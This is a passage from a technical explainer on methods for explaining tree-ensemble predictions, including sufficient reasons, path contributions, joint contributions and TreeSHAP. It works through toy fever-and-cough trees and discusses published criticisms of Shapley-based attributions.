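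However, coverage is a questionable measure of generality because it counts possible combinations of values instead of actual patients. A region can score well by covering combinations that almost never occur. Similarly, a sufficient reason must hold for every combination of the remaining features' values, including impossible ones, so it may include features that no real case needs.

Some methods save time by giving up minimality but keep the guarantee. A notebook from CRIL, a computer science laboratory at the University of Artois in France, describes one for boosted trees. The method fixes some of the input's feature values, finds the least favorable leaf still reachable in each tree, and adds up the values of those leaves. If the total still gives the same class, the fixed values guarantee the prediction.

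With "no fever" fixed, the highest reachable values in trees A and B are 0 and 10. Their average is 5, so there is no alarm. This check is fast because it treats each tree separately, but it may keep a feature that it could have dropped. For example, one tree's worst leaf might require an age below 30 and another's an age above 60. No patient can reach both leaves, but the method still adds their values.

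For random forests, *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proposes "majoritary reasons", feature values that fix the individual votes of more than half the trees. In its experiments, they were generally quicker to find than sufficient reasons, and shorter. They can be shorter even though every majoritary reason contains a sufficient reason, because a search that drops features one at a time often misses the shortest sufficient reason.

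### Showing one representative tree

Another way to avoid thousands of tests is to show the reader a single tree that stands for the forest. Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Prediction*, build one from the forest's own splits. They make a one-split tree from each of these splits and keep the tree with the lowest average distance to the trees in the forest. They then add splits in the same way until the distance stops falling. The distance can compare the trees' predictions, the features they split on, or those features weighted by how high in the tree they appear.

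On 21 benchmark data sets, these trees chose which features to split on much more consistently than ordinary decision trees did when trained on different parts of the data, but they predicted slightly less well. Mairhöfer and colleagues used the tree as a model in its own right and compared its predictions only with the actual outcomes, so they did not measure fidelity, meaning how closely the tree's predictions match the forest's. A tree could predict outcomes well and still disagree with the forest about many individual patients, particularly if the distance used to build it compared only the features and not the predictions.

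A small tree also can't show much of what a forest does. One of their example trees predicts a measure of blood sugar with three splits and four leaves, so it can give only four different predictions. It doesn't show how many of the forest's trees gave a different prediction for a patient, or which features mattered only in unusual cases. The four-leaf income tree from Liu and colleagues explained about half as much variance as their boosted model, which gives an idea of how much a tree of that size may lose, though they did not choose it to represent that model. Picking one of a boosted model's own trees to represent it would make little sense, since each later tree only corrects the ones before it.

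### What can be said for paths

Even if many tests on a path are redundant, one can defend the path as a record of how the program computed its output, including the redundant tests. Suppose a clinic enters a patient's temperature as 98 degrees Fahrenheit in a model that expects Celsius. The path shows that the patient passed the test "temperature above 38", so someone may notice the mistake. If another feature guarantees the prediction, a sufficient reason can omit temperature, and the mistake would then be hidden. The path through a single tree also guarantees its prediction, so redundant tests may make it longer than necessary but don't make it wrong.

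Paths also leave less room than sufficient reasons for picking a convenient explanation. In one of the trees that Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva examined, a single path of ten tests had 39 sufficient reasons. A lender with such a model could show a rejected applicant whichever one leaves out a sensitive feature. Once the tree is fixed, each applicant has only one path, but the training algorithm may have chosen just as arbitrarily among several equivalent trees.

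## Turning a path into credit for each feature

A simple way to turn paths into credit is to count tests. *An Interactive Visual Tool to Enhance Understanding of Random Forest Predictions* (Gurung, Lindgren and Boström, 2020) splits an input's paths into individual tests and ranks the features by how often they appear. For one patient in a forest that predicts diabetes, glucose appeared 918 times and body mass index 550 times. The tool also plots how close to the root each test was. But a count doesn't show how far the glucose tests moved the prediction, or in which direction.

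Path contributions use the node values instead. When the input moves from a node to one of its children, the method credits the change in node value to the feature tested at the parent. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) gives the example of a small tree that predicts house prices around Boston in thousands of dollars. The root's value is 22.60. Along one path, the test on the number of rooms lowers the value by 2.64, the test on the share of low-status residents by 5.04, and the test on air pollution by 1.96. The path ends in a leaf with a value of about 12.95.

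### Why the contributions add up

Let $n_0, n_1, \dots, n_d$ be the nodes on an input's path from root to leaf, and let $v(n)$ be the value of node $n$. The path contribution of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{k\,:\,n_{k-1}\text{ splits on } j} \left[v(n_k) - v(n_{k-1})\right]$$

If the path tests a feature several times, the changes add up. A feature that the path never tests gets 0.

The root's value is the baseline. The baseline plus all the contributions equals the tree's prediction. To prove this, note that every step on the path belongs to exactly one feature, so adding up the contributions counts each step once, and the values in between cancel:

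$$\sum_j \phi_j = [v(n_1)-v(n_0)] + [v(n_2)-v(n_1)] + \dots + [v(n_d)-v(n_{d-1})] = v(n_d) - v(n_0)$$

$$\text{so}\quad v(n_0) + \sum_j \phi_j = v(n_d) = f(x)$$

This is a telescoping sum. It is a useful check on the code, but it doesn't prove that the credit went to the right features. In tree A, a patient with both symptoms gets 60 points more than the baseline, and a method that gave all 60 to Fever would also pass.

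### From one tree to an ensemble

A forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, so its baseline is the average of the root values and each feature's contribution is the average of its contributions in the trees. For the patient with a fever and a cough, the two example trees give:

| | Baseline | Fever | Cough | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 20 | +20 | +40 | 80 |
| Tree B | 25 | +40 | +25 | 90 |
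| Average | 22.5 | +30 | +32.5 | 85 |

In tree A, the patient moves from the root (20) to the node for patients with a fever (40) and then to the leaf (80). In tree B, the Cough test comes first and raises the value from 25 to 50, and the Fever test then raises it to 90. Fever gets more credit than Cough in tree B only because it comes second. Shapley values remove this dependence on order by averaging over all orders.

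Averaging across trees can also hide disagreement between them. In *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method*, Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues (2013) work through a forest of two trees for ten iris flowers from two species. For one flower, every feature has a contribution of 0 because the two trees predict different species and their changes cancel.

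In classification, each feature gets one contribution per class. These add up to 0 across the classes, because a test that raises the probability of one class must lower the others by the same total. For each class, the average root value plus all the features' contributions equals the forest's output exactly if the forest averages the class proportions in the leaves, as scikit-learn does. If each tree casts a single vote instead, the two can differ. For example, a leaf with 70% ill patients has a node value of 0.7, but the tree's vote for "ill" counts as 1. Palczewska and colleagues note that their contributions match the share of votes exactly only when every leaf contains a single class.

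For a boosted model, each tree's contributions are multiplied by the learning rate, then added across trees instead of averaged. The baseline is the starting value plus the scaled root values. For example, the boosted version of tree A starts at 20 and has a learning rate of 0.1. For a patient with both symptoms, its first tree goes from 0 at the root to 20 after the Fever test and 60 at the leaf. After scaling, Fever adds 2 points and Cough adds 4, so the prediction after one tree is 26. After 50 trees, the totals are about 19.9 for Fever and 39.8 for Cough, almost the same as in tree A itself. In a boosted classifier, the contributions are in log-odds, like the leaf values.

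Some libraries store values only for the leaves. ELI5, a Python library that explains XGBoost predictions, fills in each parent's value as a weighted average of its children's values. The weights are XGBoost's "cover", which for squared error is the number of training examples. ELI5 leaves out the base score, so anyone who compares its total with XGBoost's raw output has to add it first. ELI5 comes with a warning that it may give wrong results with XGBoost 2.0 and later.

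### Origins and software

The method came from chemistry. Kuz'min, Polishchuk and colleagues developed it in *Interpretation of QSAR Models Based on Random Forest Methods* (2011) to find which parts of a molecule affected a forest's prediction of a chemical property. With a suitable description of the molecule, their algorithm could calculate each atom's contribution, which can help chemists design new compounds. It worked for numerical predictions, and Palczewska and colleagues extended it to predictions of classes.

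Ando Saabas came up with the same idea independently and published it on his data-science blog in 2014. He then released treeinterpreter, a Python package that computes the contributions for scikit-learn's trees and forests. Lundberg and colleagues therefore call the approach the Saabas method. Loecher calls the results conditional feature contributions.

In *random forest interpretation with scikit learn*, Saabas used the package to compare two districts in the Boston data. The baseline was 25.3. The forest predicted 30.8 for one district, where the number of rooms contributed +2.7, and 22.4 for the other, where it contributed −4.9. He also compared two groups of districts whose average predictions differed by 3.7. Averaging the contributions within each group showed that the share of low-status residents accounted for 2.8 of this difference. The same comparison can help explain why a model's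 predictions have drifted on newer data, since the baseline is fixed and the contributions must account for the whole change.

### How a contribution differs from a regression coefficient

A list of contributions looks like the output of a linear regression, where each feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value. In a regression, however, the same value of a feature always earns the same credit. In a tree ensemble, the credit depends on the other features too. These are the contributions for all four kinds of patient in the average of trees A and B:

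| Patient | Baseline | Fever | Cough | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 22.5 | −10 | −12.5 | 0 |
| Cough only | 22.5 | −30 | +12.5 | 5 |
| Fever only | 22.5 | +10 | −32.5 | 0 |
| Both symptoms | 22.5 | +30 | +32.5 | 85 |

A fever gets 30 points of credit for a patient with a cough and 10 for a patient without one. The second patient's output would be 0 with or without the fever, so the 10 points don't measure what the fever added to the score. They come from tree A, where the node value rises from 20 to 40 after the Fever test, because half of the patients with a fever also have a cough, and then falls to 0 after the Cough test. A contribution therefore describes how the average prediction changed as the tests narrowed down the group of patients. To find out what would happen if one feature changed, you have to change it and run the model again.

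There is still an exact link with regression. Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025), in *Local MDI+*, build on a result that a regression tree gives the same predictions as a linear regression with one column per split. The column has a positive value for examples that go one way at the split, a negative value for those that go the other way, and 0 for examples that never reach it. Tree A becomes

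$$f_A = 20 + 20F + 40C$$

Here $F$ is 1 for patients with a fever and −1 for the rest. $C$ is 1 for patients with a fever and a cough, −1 for those with a fever but no cough, and 0 for those without a fever. The Cough split among patients without a fever has a coefficient of 0, so the formula omits it. Each term is the path contribution of one split. The coefficients are the same for every patient, but $C$ depends on both symptoms, so the credit for a cough can differ between patients.

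Liang and colleagues use this link to change the method. They add the original features as extra columns and refit the regression with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients, using out-of-bag examples as well as those used to grow the tree. On twelve real data sets, they kept only the features each method ranked highest and measured how well a model could predict from them. Their method did about 10% better on average than existing ones. But its scores add up to the refitted regression's output, which can differ from the forest's, so they no longer break down the forest's prediction.

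### Exclusive-or and joint contributions

Path contributions work worst when features matter only in combination. In *Random forest interpretation* (2016), Saabas illustrates this with exclusive-or, the earlier label that is 1 when exactly one of two symptoms is present. If a tree tests Fever first, the node value stays at 0.5, and the Cough test then moves it to 0 or 1. Fever gets no credit for any patient and Cough gets all of it (+0.5 or −0.5), although the prediction depends equally on both.

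A reader of Saabas's blog had raised this example as an objection to comparing the method with linear models. Saabas replied that a linear regression does no better on exclusive-or. That is true, since its best fit predicts 0.5 for everyone, but its coefficients of 0 correctly describe a model that doesn't use either feature. The tree does use Fever, although Fever's contribution of 0 suggests that it doesn't.

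Saabas's solution was joint contributions, which treeinterpreter has supported since version 0.2. These credit each change in node value to the set of all features tested so far on the path. In the exclusive-or tree, {Fever} gets 0 and {Fever, Cough} gets the full 0.5. The telescoping proof still holds because each step belongs to exactly one set. For the patient with both symptoms, the average of trees A and B now breaks down as

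$$85 = 22.5 + \underbrace{10}_{\{\text{Fever}\}} + \underbrace{12.5}_{\{\text{Cough}\}} + \underbrace{40}_{\{\text{Fever, Cough}\}}$$

This shows that most of the increase came after both symptoms were known, which the single-feature credits of 30 and 32.5 hide.

Crediting sets of features makes the list much longer. With $m$ features there are $2^m - 1$ possible sets, or 8,191 for the 13 features in the Boston data. A path with $d$ tests adds at most $d$ sets, so one input can't produce all of them in a small forest, but 500 trees of depth 6 could still produce up to 3,000 terms. When Saabas compared two groups of Boston districts in this way, the average predictions differed by 4.05. The number of rooms together with the share of low-status residents accounted for 2.03, and the number of rooms alone for 0.69. A set of six features further down the list was hard to interpret, and its contribution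 of 0.02 was too small to matter.

A joint contribution also doesn't prove that the features interact, because the set includes every feature tested higher up the path, whether or not it changes the later test's effect. Suppose a score is 20 points for a cough plus 10 for a fever, and all four combinations are equally common. If a tree tests Cough first, its prediction for a patient with both symptoms goes from 15 to 25 to 30. The last 5 points go to {Cough, Fever}, even though a fever adds the same 10 points with or without a cough.

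*Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) looks for sets of features that recur across many trees. Its method, LocalLSSFind, records each feature together with the direction the path took, so "high glucose" and "low glucose" count separately. It keeps a set only if the set appears often enough both on paths throughout the forest and on the input's own paths. This shortens the list, but the method measures how common a set is, so it doesn't divide up the prediction the way joint contributions do.

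### Using contributions to judge a prediction

Palczewska and colleagues suggested that contributions could also show when to distrust a forest. For each class, they take the training examples that the forest classified correctly and compute each feature's median contribution, which gives a typical pattern for the class. They consider a new prediction reliable if most trees agree on it and its contributions are close to the typical pattern.

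One test of this method used a forest of 500 trees that classified breast tissue samples as benign or malignant and got 183 of 189 test cases right. About 80% of the test cases that it called malignant were very close to the typical pattern. In two unusual cases, 70% and 77% of the trees voted malignant. Cell area and perimeter, which normally point towards cancer, pointed strongly away from it in these cases, and three features that usually matter little made up the difference. Both samples were malignant, so an unusual pattern doesn't necessarily mean the prediction is wrong.

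The best evidence for their idea is a pair of iris flowers. The forest assigned one to the species Versicolour with 88% of the votes and the other to Virginica with 86%. Petal length and petal width typically contribute between 0.25 and 0.35 each. For the Virginica flower they contributed 0.26 and 0.34, and the prediction was right. For the other flower they contributed 0.05 and 0.45, and the prediction was wrong even though it had a slightly larger share of the votes.

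A class may have more than one typical pattern, so Palczewska and colleagues also grouped the training examples by their contributions. In the breast tissue data, one large group contained 213 of the 241 benign examples and another contained 109 of the 139 malignant ones. They then measured how far a new case is from the center of such a group by

$$\sum_j \frac{(\phi_j - \mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}$$

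where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the mean and variance of feature $j$'s contribution within the group. Dividing by the variance means that a deviation counts for more if the feature's contribution is normally stable. The formula treats the features' contributions as independent, which they acknowledge is not strictly true.

The typical patterns were fairly stable when they trained 100 forests on different random parts of the data. But they didn't report whether predictions with unusual patterns were wrong more often than others with the same share of votes. The trees also agreed less in the smaller groups, so the votes alone would have flagged many of those cases. The comparison matters because in Park's study of majority-class switches, most of the gap in accuracy had other causes. Two iris flowers are too few to tell whether contribution patterns would flag errors better than votes do.

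## Why the order of splits distorts the credit, and how Shapley values average over orders

Path contributions give an odd result when you compare tree A with tree B. Both trees add 80 points for having both symptoms, but tree B also adds 10 points for a cough, so it relies on Cough more. Yet for a patient with both symptoms, the credit for Cough falls from 40 in tree A to 25 in tree B. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, used a pair of trees like these to argue against path contributions:

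1. If a model changes so that it relies more on a feature, the credit for that feature should not fall.
2. From tree A to tree B, reliance on Cough rises.
3. From tree A to tree B, the path contribution of Cough falls.
4. So path contributions are not a sound measure of reliance.

They call the requirement in the first premise consistency, and gain fails it too. Without consistency, a larger credit doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies on the feature more, so ranking features by credit makes little sense. One could still defend path contributions as accurately describing how the average prediction changed along the path, but most people who read a list of credits want to know which features mattered.

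The cause is the order of the tests. A patient gets the 80 points only with both symptoms, so the symptom tested second gets more of the credit. The next table shows how this patient's expected output changes as you learn the two symptoms in each order.

| Order | Tree A: Fever | Tree A: Cough | Tree B: Fever | Tree B: Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then Cough | +20 | +40 | +20 | +45 |
| Cough, then Fever | +40 | +20 | +40 | +25 |
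| Average | +30 | +30 | +30 | +35 |

In either order, Cough gets 5 points more credit in tree B than in tree A. Its path contribution is lower in tree B only because tree A tests Fever first and tree B tests Cough first, so the two contributions come from different orders.

### The Shapley value

The last row of the table contains the Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features. Let $N$ be the set of all $M$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the expected output when you know only the input's values for the features in $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

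$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all $M!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, each order has a weight of one half. In tree B, $v$ is 25 with nothing known, 45 with only Fever known, 50 with only Cough known and 90 with both known, so the Shapley value for Cough is ½(50 − 25) + ½(90 − 45) = 35.

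Shapley values add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. The steps in any single order telescope to that difference, as path contributions do, and averaging over orders doesn't change the total. A feature that never changes $v$ gets 0, which Lundberg and Lee call missingness.

Consistency also follows from the formula. Stated exactly, it says that if a second model has a function $v'$ with

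$$v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \;\ge\; v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \quad \text{for every } S$$

then feature $i$ must get at least as much credit in the second model as in the first. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these differences with fixed positive weights, so it can't fall if none of them falls. A path contribution uses only one of the differences, and a change in the tree can change which one.

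No other way of dividing the credit has all three properties. That theorem is the main argument for Shapley values, but it takes $v$ as given, so it doesn't determine what a model's expected output is when some features are unknown.

### Longer chains of conditions

The distortion grows with the depth of the tree. Suppose a tree tests for four symptoms and outputs 80 if a patient has all of them and 0 otherwise. The symptoms are independent, and each is present in half of all patients. For a patient with all four, the node values along the path are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. The path contributions are therefore 5, 10, 20 and 40, although the four symptoms play the same role. Each symptom's Shapley value is 18.75. With ten symptoms, the last one tested would get 40 points and the first less than a tenth of a point.

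Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, ran this test on trees for such AND functions. Path contributions gave splits near the root much less credit than splits near the leaves, while Shapley values gave every feature equal credit. They find this bias especially troubling because greedy training tends to put the strongest features near the root. The bias affects only the part of a prediction that depends on combinations of features. If independent features just add points, the order of splits doesn't change the credit each one gets.

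In an ensemble, some of the distortion cancels. For the patient with both symptoms, the average path contributions over trees A and B were 30 for Fever and 32.5 for Cough. These equal the average Shapley values because tree A gives Cough 10 points too many and tree B gives it 10 too few. Lundberg and colleagues proved more generally that path contributions equal Shapley values for yes/no features in an ensemble of infinitely many fully grown trees that choose their splits at random. Each path then tests all the features in a random order, so averaging over trees is the same as averaging over orders. Real trees choose their splits greedily and usually stop well before testing every feature, so the cancellation is only partial.

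### Computing the expected output when features are unknown

TreeSHAP is an algorithm that computes Shapley values for trees. The second half of its name stands for "Shapley additive explanations". Its original version gets $v(S)$ from the number of training examples at each node. If a node tests a known feature, the input follows its usual branch. If the feature is unknown, the input goes down both branches, and the algorithm averages the results in proportion to the training examples that went each way:

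```
value(node, x, S):
    if node is a leaf:
        return its value
    if node splits on a feature in S:
        return value(the child that x goes to, x, S)
    p = share of the node's training examples that went left
    return p * value(left child, x, S)
         + (1 - p) * value(right child, x, S)
```

For example, suppose you know that a patient has a fever and want the expected output of tree B. The root tests Cough, which is unknown, so you follow both branches. The left branch gives 0 and the right branch gives 90. Half the training examples went down each branch, so the expected output is 45.

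Applying the Shapley formula directly requires running this procedure for every set $S$, which is impractical with many features. $M$ features have $2^M$ sets, which is about a million for 20 features and about $10^{30}$ for 100.

### Tracking the sizes of sets instead of the sets

The fast version of TreeSHAP goes through the leaves instead of the sets. Each distinct feature $j$ on the path to a leaf needs only two numbers. One is $o_j$, which is 1 if the input passes all of the path's tests on that feature and 0 otherwise. The other is $z_j$, the share of training examples that went the path's way at those tests, multiplied together if there are several. A known feature multiplies the leaf's weight by $o_j$ and an unknown one by $z_j$, so a leaf with value $\nu_\ell$ adds

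$$\nu_\ell \prod_{j \in S} o_j \prod_{j \notin S} z_j$$

to $v(S)$, where both products cover only features on the path. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) starts from the same product.

The weights in the Shapley formula depend only on the size of $S$. The algorithm can therefore group all sets of the same size and keep one total per size. Let $c_s$ be the sum of these products over all sets of $s$ known features. When a new feature joins the path, the algorithm updates the list by

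$$c_s^{\text{new}} = z\,c_s + o\,c_{s-1}$$

because the new feature is either unknown, which leaves the size at $s$, or known, which raises it from $s-1$ to $s$. Running the update backwards removes a feature. The whole algorithm is then:

```
credit = 0 for every feature
for each leaf, reached by walking down from the root:
    c = list of totals, updated at each new feature on the way
    k = number of distinct features on the path
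    for each feature i on the path:
        c_i = c with feature i removed
        w = sum over s = 0 ... k-1 of
            s! * (k-s-1)! / k! * c_i[s]
        credit[i] += leaf value * (o[i] - z[i]) * w
```

In tree B, only two leaves have values other than 0. For the patient with both symptoms, the leaf with value 90 has $o = 1$ and $z = 0.5$ for both features. After removing Cough, the list for Fever is (0.5, 1), and weighting both entries by one half gives $w = 0.75$. Cough gets 90 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 33.75 from this leaf. At the leaf for a cough without a fever, $o$ is 0 for Fever, so $w = 0.25$ and Cough gets 10 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.25. Cough's total is 35, as before.

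If a tree is at most $D$ levels deep, the list has at most $D + 1$ entries, and removing one feature takes about $D$ steps. A leaf has up to $D$ features to remove, so each leaf takes up to about $D^2$ steps. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, the running time grows as $TLD^2$ and no longer depends on the number of features not on a path.

Lundberg and colleagues report that the fast algorithm takes 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction of an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. They confirmed that it was correct by comparing it with the slow algorithm on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features. General methods that estimate Shapley values by sampling take much longer. For data on 10,745 visits by kidney patients, with 333 features, they would have needed almost two days of processor time to reach the required precision.

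### Separating out interactions

Shapley values split the credit for a combination of features equally, so a reader can't tell whether Cough earned its 30 points in tree A alone or together with Fever. SHAP interaction values separate the two. With only two features, the total interaction is

$$v(\{F,C\}) - v(\{F\}) - v(\{C\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

which is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20 in tree A. The increase of 60 therefore consists of 20 points for Fever, 20 for Cough and 20 for the combination. In tree B, the increase of 65 consists of 20, 25 and 20. The 5 extra points belong to Cough alone, as they should, since a cough adds 10 points to the score and half the patients have one.

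Interaction values also avoid a weakness of the joint contributions from the previous section, which can give credit to a pair of features that don't interact. If a cough and a fever each add a fixed number of points, their interaction value is 0. Computing these values takes about $M$ times longer, because the algorithm repeats the calculation for each feature.

Lundberg and colleagues used Shapley values to explain a model's predictions of the risk of death, using survival data for 14,407 Americans. The Shapley value of a systolic blood pressure of 180 ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 across people, on the model's logarithmic risk scale. Most of this spread came from an interaction with age, because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people.

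### Two versions of TreeSHAP

The original version is called path-dependent because it averages over branches using the counts stored in the tree. The interventional version uses a set of background examples instead, usually a sample of the training data. It keeps the input's own values for the features in $S$, copies the others from a background example, runs the model, and averages over the examples:

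$$v(S) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} f(x_S,\, b^{(r)}_{\text{not } S})$$

where $b^{(r)}$ is the $r$-th of $R$ background examples. You can think of it as comparing the patient with one other patient at a time. In tree A, the patient with both symptoms scores 80 points more than a patient with neither, and each symptom gets 40. Compared with a patient who has only a cough, Fever gets all 80. Compared with one who has only a fever, Cough gets all 80. A fourth patient with both symptoms adds nothing. Averaging over the four gives 30 for each symptom.

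Both versions give the same answers if the features are independent, as they are in the data for trees A and B. They can differ when the features are correlated. Suppose that out of ten training patients, four have both symptoms, four have neither, one has only a fever and one has only a cough. The score is still 80 for both symptoms and 0 otherwise, so the baseline is 32. One tree computes this score by testing Fever first and another by testing Cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, the credits are:

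| Method | Fever tested first | Cough tested first |
|---|---|---|
| Path contributions | Fever 32, Cough 16 | Fever 16, Cough 32 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Fever 36, Cough 12 | Fever 12, Cough 36 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Fever 24, Cough 24 | Fever 24, Cough 24 |

The path-dependent version gives more credit to whichever symptom the tree tests first, even though both trees give the same output for every patient. Four of the five patients with a fever also have a cough, so in the tree that tests Fever first, the expected output is 64 when only Fever is known. When only Cough is known, the algorithm still sends half the weight down each branch at the root, because half of all patients have a fever. It ignores that 80% of patients with a cough also have a fever, so the expected output is only 40. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to the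 hidden assumption that the feature a node splits on is independent of the others.

Consistency doesn't rule out such results. In the tree that tests Cough first, the path-dependent credit for Cough is 36. If we add 10 points for a cough and the tree tests Fever first, as could happen in a random forest when Cough is not available at the root, that credit falls to 15.5, although the model now relies on Cough more. The same kind of fall counted against path contributions. The fall here doesn't contradict the theorem, because the new tree structure also changed $v$, but it means the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. With the same changes, the interventional credit for Cough rises from 24 to 29.

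Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues made this objection in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), using two trees that compute the same function and fit about equally well. Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranked a different feature first in each tree for a sizable part of the data. They worked at the lender Discover, and US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind a decision. If a lender identifies those factors with path-dependent TreeSHAP, they can depend on how the software arranged the splits.

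### What "unknown" should mean

The path-dependent version doesn't fully match its common label, "true to the data". The interventional version is commonly called "true to the model", and *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), for example, uses both labels. A version that was fully true to the data would define $v(S)$ as the average output over all patients who share the input's values for the features in $S$. For example, suppose a model gives 40 points for a fever and ignores coughs. In the ten-patient data, knowing that a patient has a cough raises the expected score from 20 to 32, because most patients with a cough have a fever. This definition would therefore give Cough 6 points of credit and Fever 14. Both versions of TreeSHAP give Cough 0, since the tree never tests it. According to Filom and colleagues, the path-dependent version doesn't in general converge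 to either of the other two definitions, even with unlimited data.

Giving Cough those 6 points makes sense if you want to know what you can infer about the likely score from a cough, but it would be misleading if you want to know what the model uses. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends values that follow the correlations when features are highly correlated, and interventional values for exploring what happens when inputs change.

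The interventional version also has a weakness. It mixes values from different people, so it may run the model on a patient who has anemia but a normal share of red blood cells in the blood, a combination that rarely appears in the training data. Its credits then depend partly on the model's outputs for patients who don't exist.

The credit also depends on the choice of background examples. The running time grows in proportion to their number, and halving the typical error takes four times as many. Lundberg and colleagues used 200, and the documentation of their Python package, shap, recommends between 100 and 1,000. Filom and colleagues found a way to avoid this trade-off between speed and accuracy for models from the CatBoost library. Every node on the same level of a CatBoost tree uses the same split, so a tree of depth 6 tests at most six features. Their method calculates the credits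 for each leaf in advance from the training counts, so explaining a prediction only requires looking them up.

In *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, the 2020 journal version of their work, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues partly accept the objection. They define Shapley values by the interventional $v$ and describe the path-dependent version as an approximation that needs no background data from the user. The 2019 preprint had called the path-dependent version the default. By 2023 the default in shap was interventional, so two reports of "SHAP values" for the same model may use different definitions. The `feature_perturbation` setting shows which definition was used.

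### Evidence from people and benchmarks

Lundberg and colleagues showed tree A to 34 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out which division of credit people consider natural. They told the participants that a person's risk rose from 20 to 80 after they were found to have fever and cough, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was 30 each, which matches the Shapley values. Fewer people gave more to Fever, which the tree tests first, and fewer still gave more to Cough, as path contributions do.

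In a second study, 33 people explained three cases from each of four small models. In one model, the symptoms only added points, while in the others, combinations of symptoms, such as having both, also affected the score. Shapley values came very close to the consensus in all 12 cases, while path contributions differed clearly in several of the cases with combinations. But in tree A, anyone would probably suggest an equal split without knowing the theory. Neither study tested whether Shapley values help people predict what a large model will do.

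The benchmarks compare the methods on larger models. A typical test keeps the features with the most positive credit, replaces the rest with their average values, and checks how high the model's output stays. The 2019 preprint used 21 such measures on eight explanation methods, and the 2020 version used 15 on ten. Both covered single trees, random forests and boosted models on the kidney data and two synthetic data sets. TreeSHAP had the best overall score each time. Path contributions came closer to it in models with more trees, as the theorem about random trees suggests.

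The benchmark favors TreeSHAP to some extent. It awards points for guaranteed consistency and for credits that add up exactly, which Shapley values have by definition. Many other measures hide features and record how the output changes, which is close to how Shapley values work. The six measures missing from the 2020 version were those that filled in hidden features using their correlations with the others. The 2019 preprint includes a warning that such measures reward methods for giving credit to correlated features. So choosing a benchmark involves the same decision about what "unknown" means.

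A test on 2,928 tweets about airlines is easier to interpret. For each tweet, Lundberg and colleagues took the word that a method ranked as contributing most to a negative score, replaced its value with the value from another tweet chosen at random, and ran the model again. The scores rose most in total when they chose the words by Shapley value. This supports using Shapley values to find the single most influential feature, but it is little evidence about exactly how to divide credit among the rest.

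### When an irrelevant feature gets the credit

The most serious recent criticism comes from researchers who work on sufficient reasons, the minimal sets of feature values that guarantee a prediction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes/no features. The model outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is "yes". If feature 1 is "no", it outputs 1.5 when feature 2 is "yes" and −0.5 when feature 2 is "no". All four combinations are equally common. For an input with two "yes" values, feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, and feature 2 makes no difference. But the Shapley values are the other way around:

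| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 first | +0.25 | 0 |
| Feature 2 first | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Average | 0 | +0.25 |

Path contributions would give feature 1 all of the credit in a tree that tests it first, so averaging over orders makes the answer worse in this case. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that the problem extends beyond this example, and that in some classifiers a feature that belongs to no sufficient reason has the largest Shapley value.

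*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces such results to the expected values, which include parts of the model that have nothing to do with the input's own prediction. Changing those parts can therefore change the scores. For example, if the two outputs for a "no" on feature 1 were both 0, the Shapley values would be 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, but the input's output and the reason that guarantees it would stay the same.

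The Shapley values are correct as a division of the difference between this output and the average output, an average that includes all the other leaves. In the example, learning that feature 2 is "yes" raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. Feature 1 gets 0 because its effects of +0.25 and −0.25 cancel, not because it has no effect. But many users read the scores as a ranking of what decided the prediction, and that reading would be wrong here.

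Létoffé and colleagues quote another defense of SHAP, based on its many uses in leading journals and the more than 34,000 citations of the original paper by May 2025. They answer that popularity can't establish rigor. The citations do show that many researchers find the scores useful, but in most applications nobody knows the right answer, so a wrong ranking could easily go unnoticed.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but redefining $v(S)$ as 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, feature 1 then gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. A feature gets a score of 0 exactly when it belongs to no sufficient reason. But the new scores don't show how much a feature changes the output. For the patient with both symptoms, Fever and Cough each get 0.5 in both tree A and tree B, so the scores don't reflect the extra 10 points for a cough.

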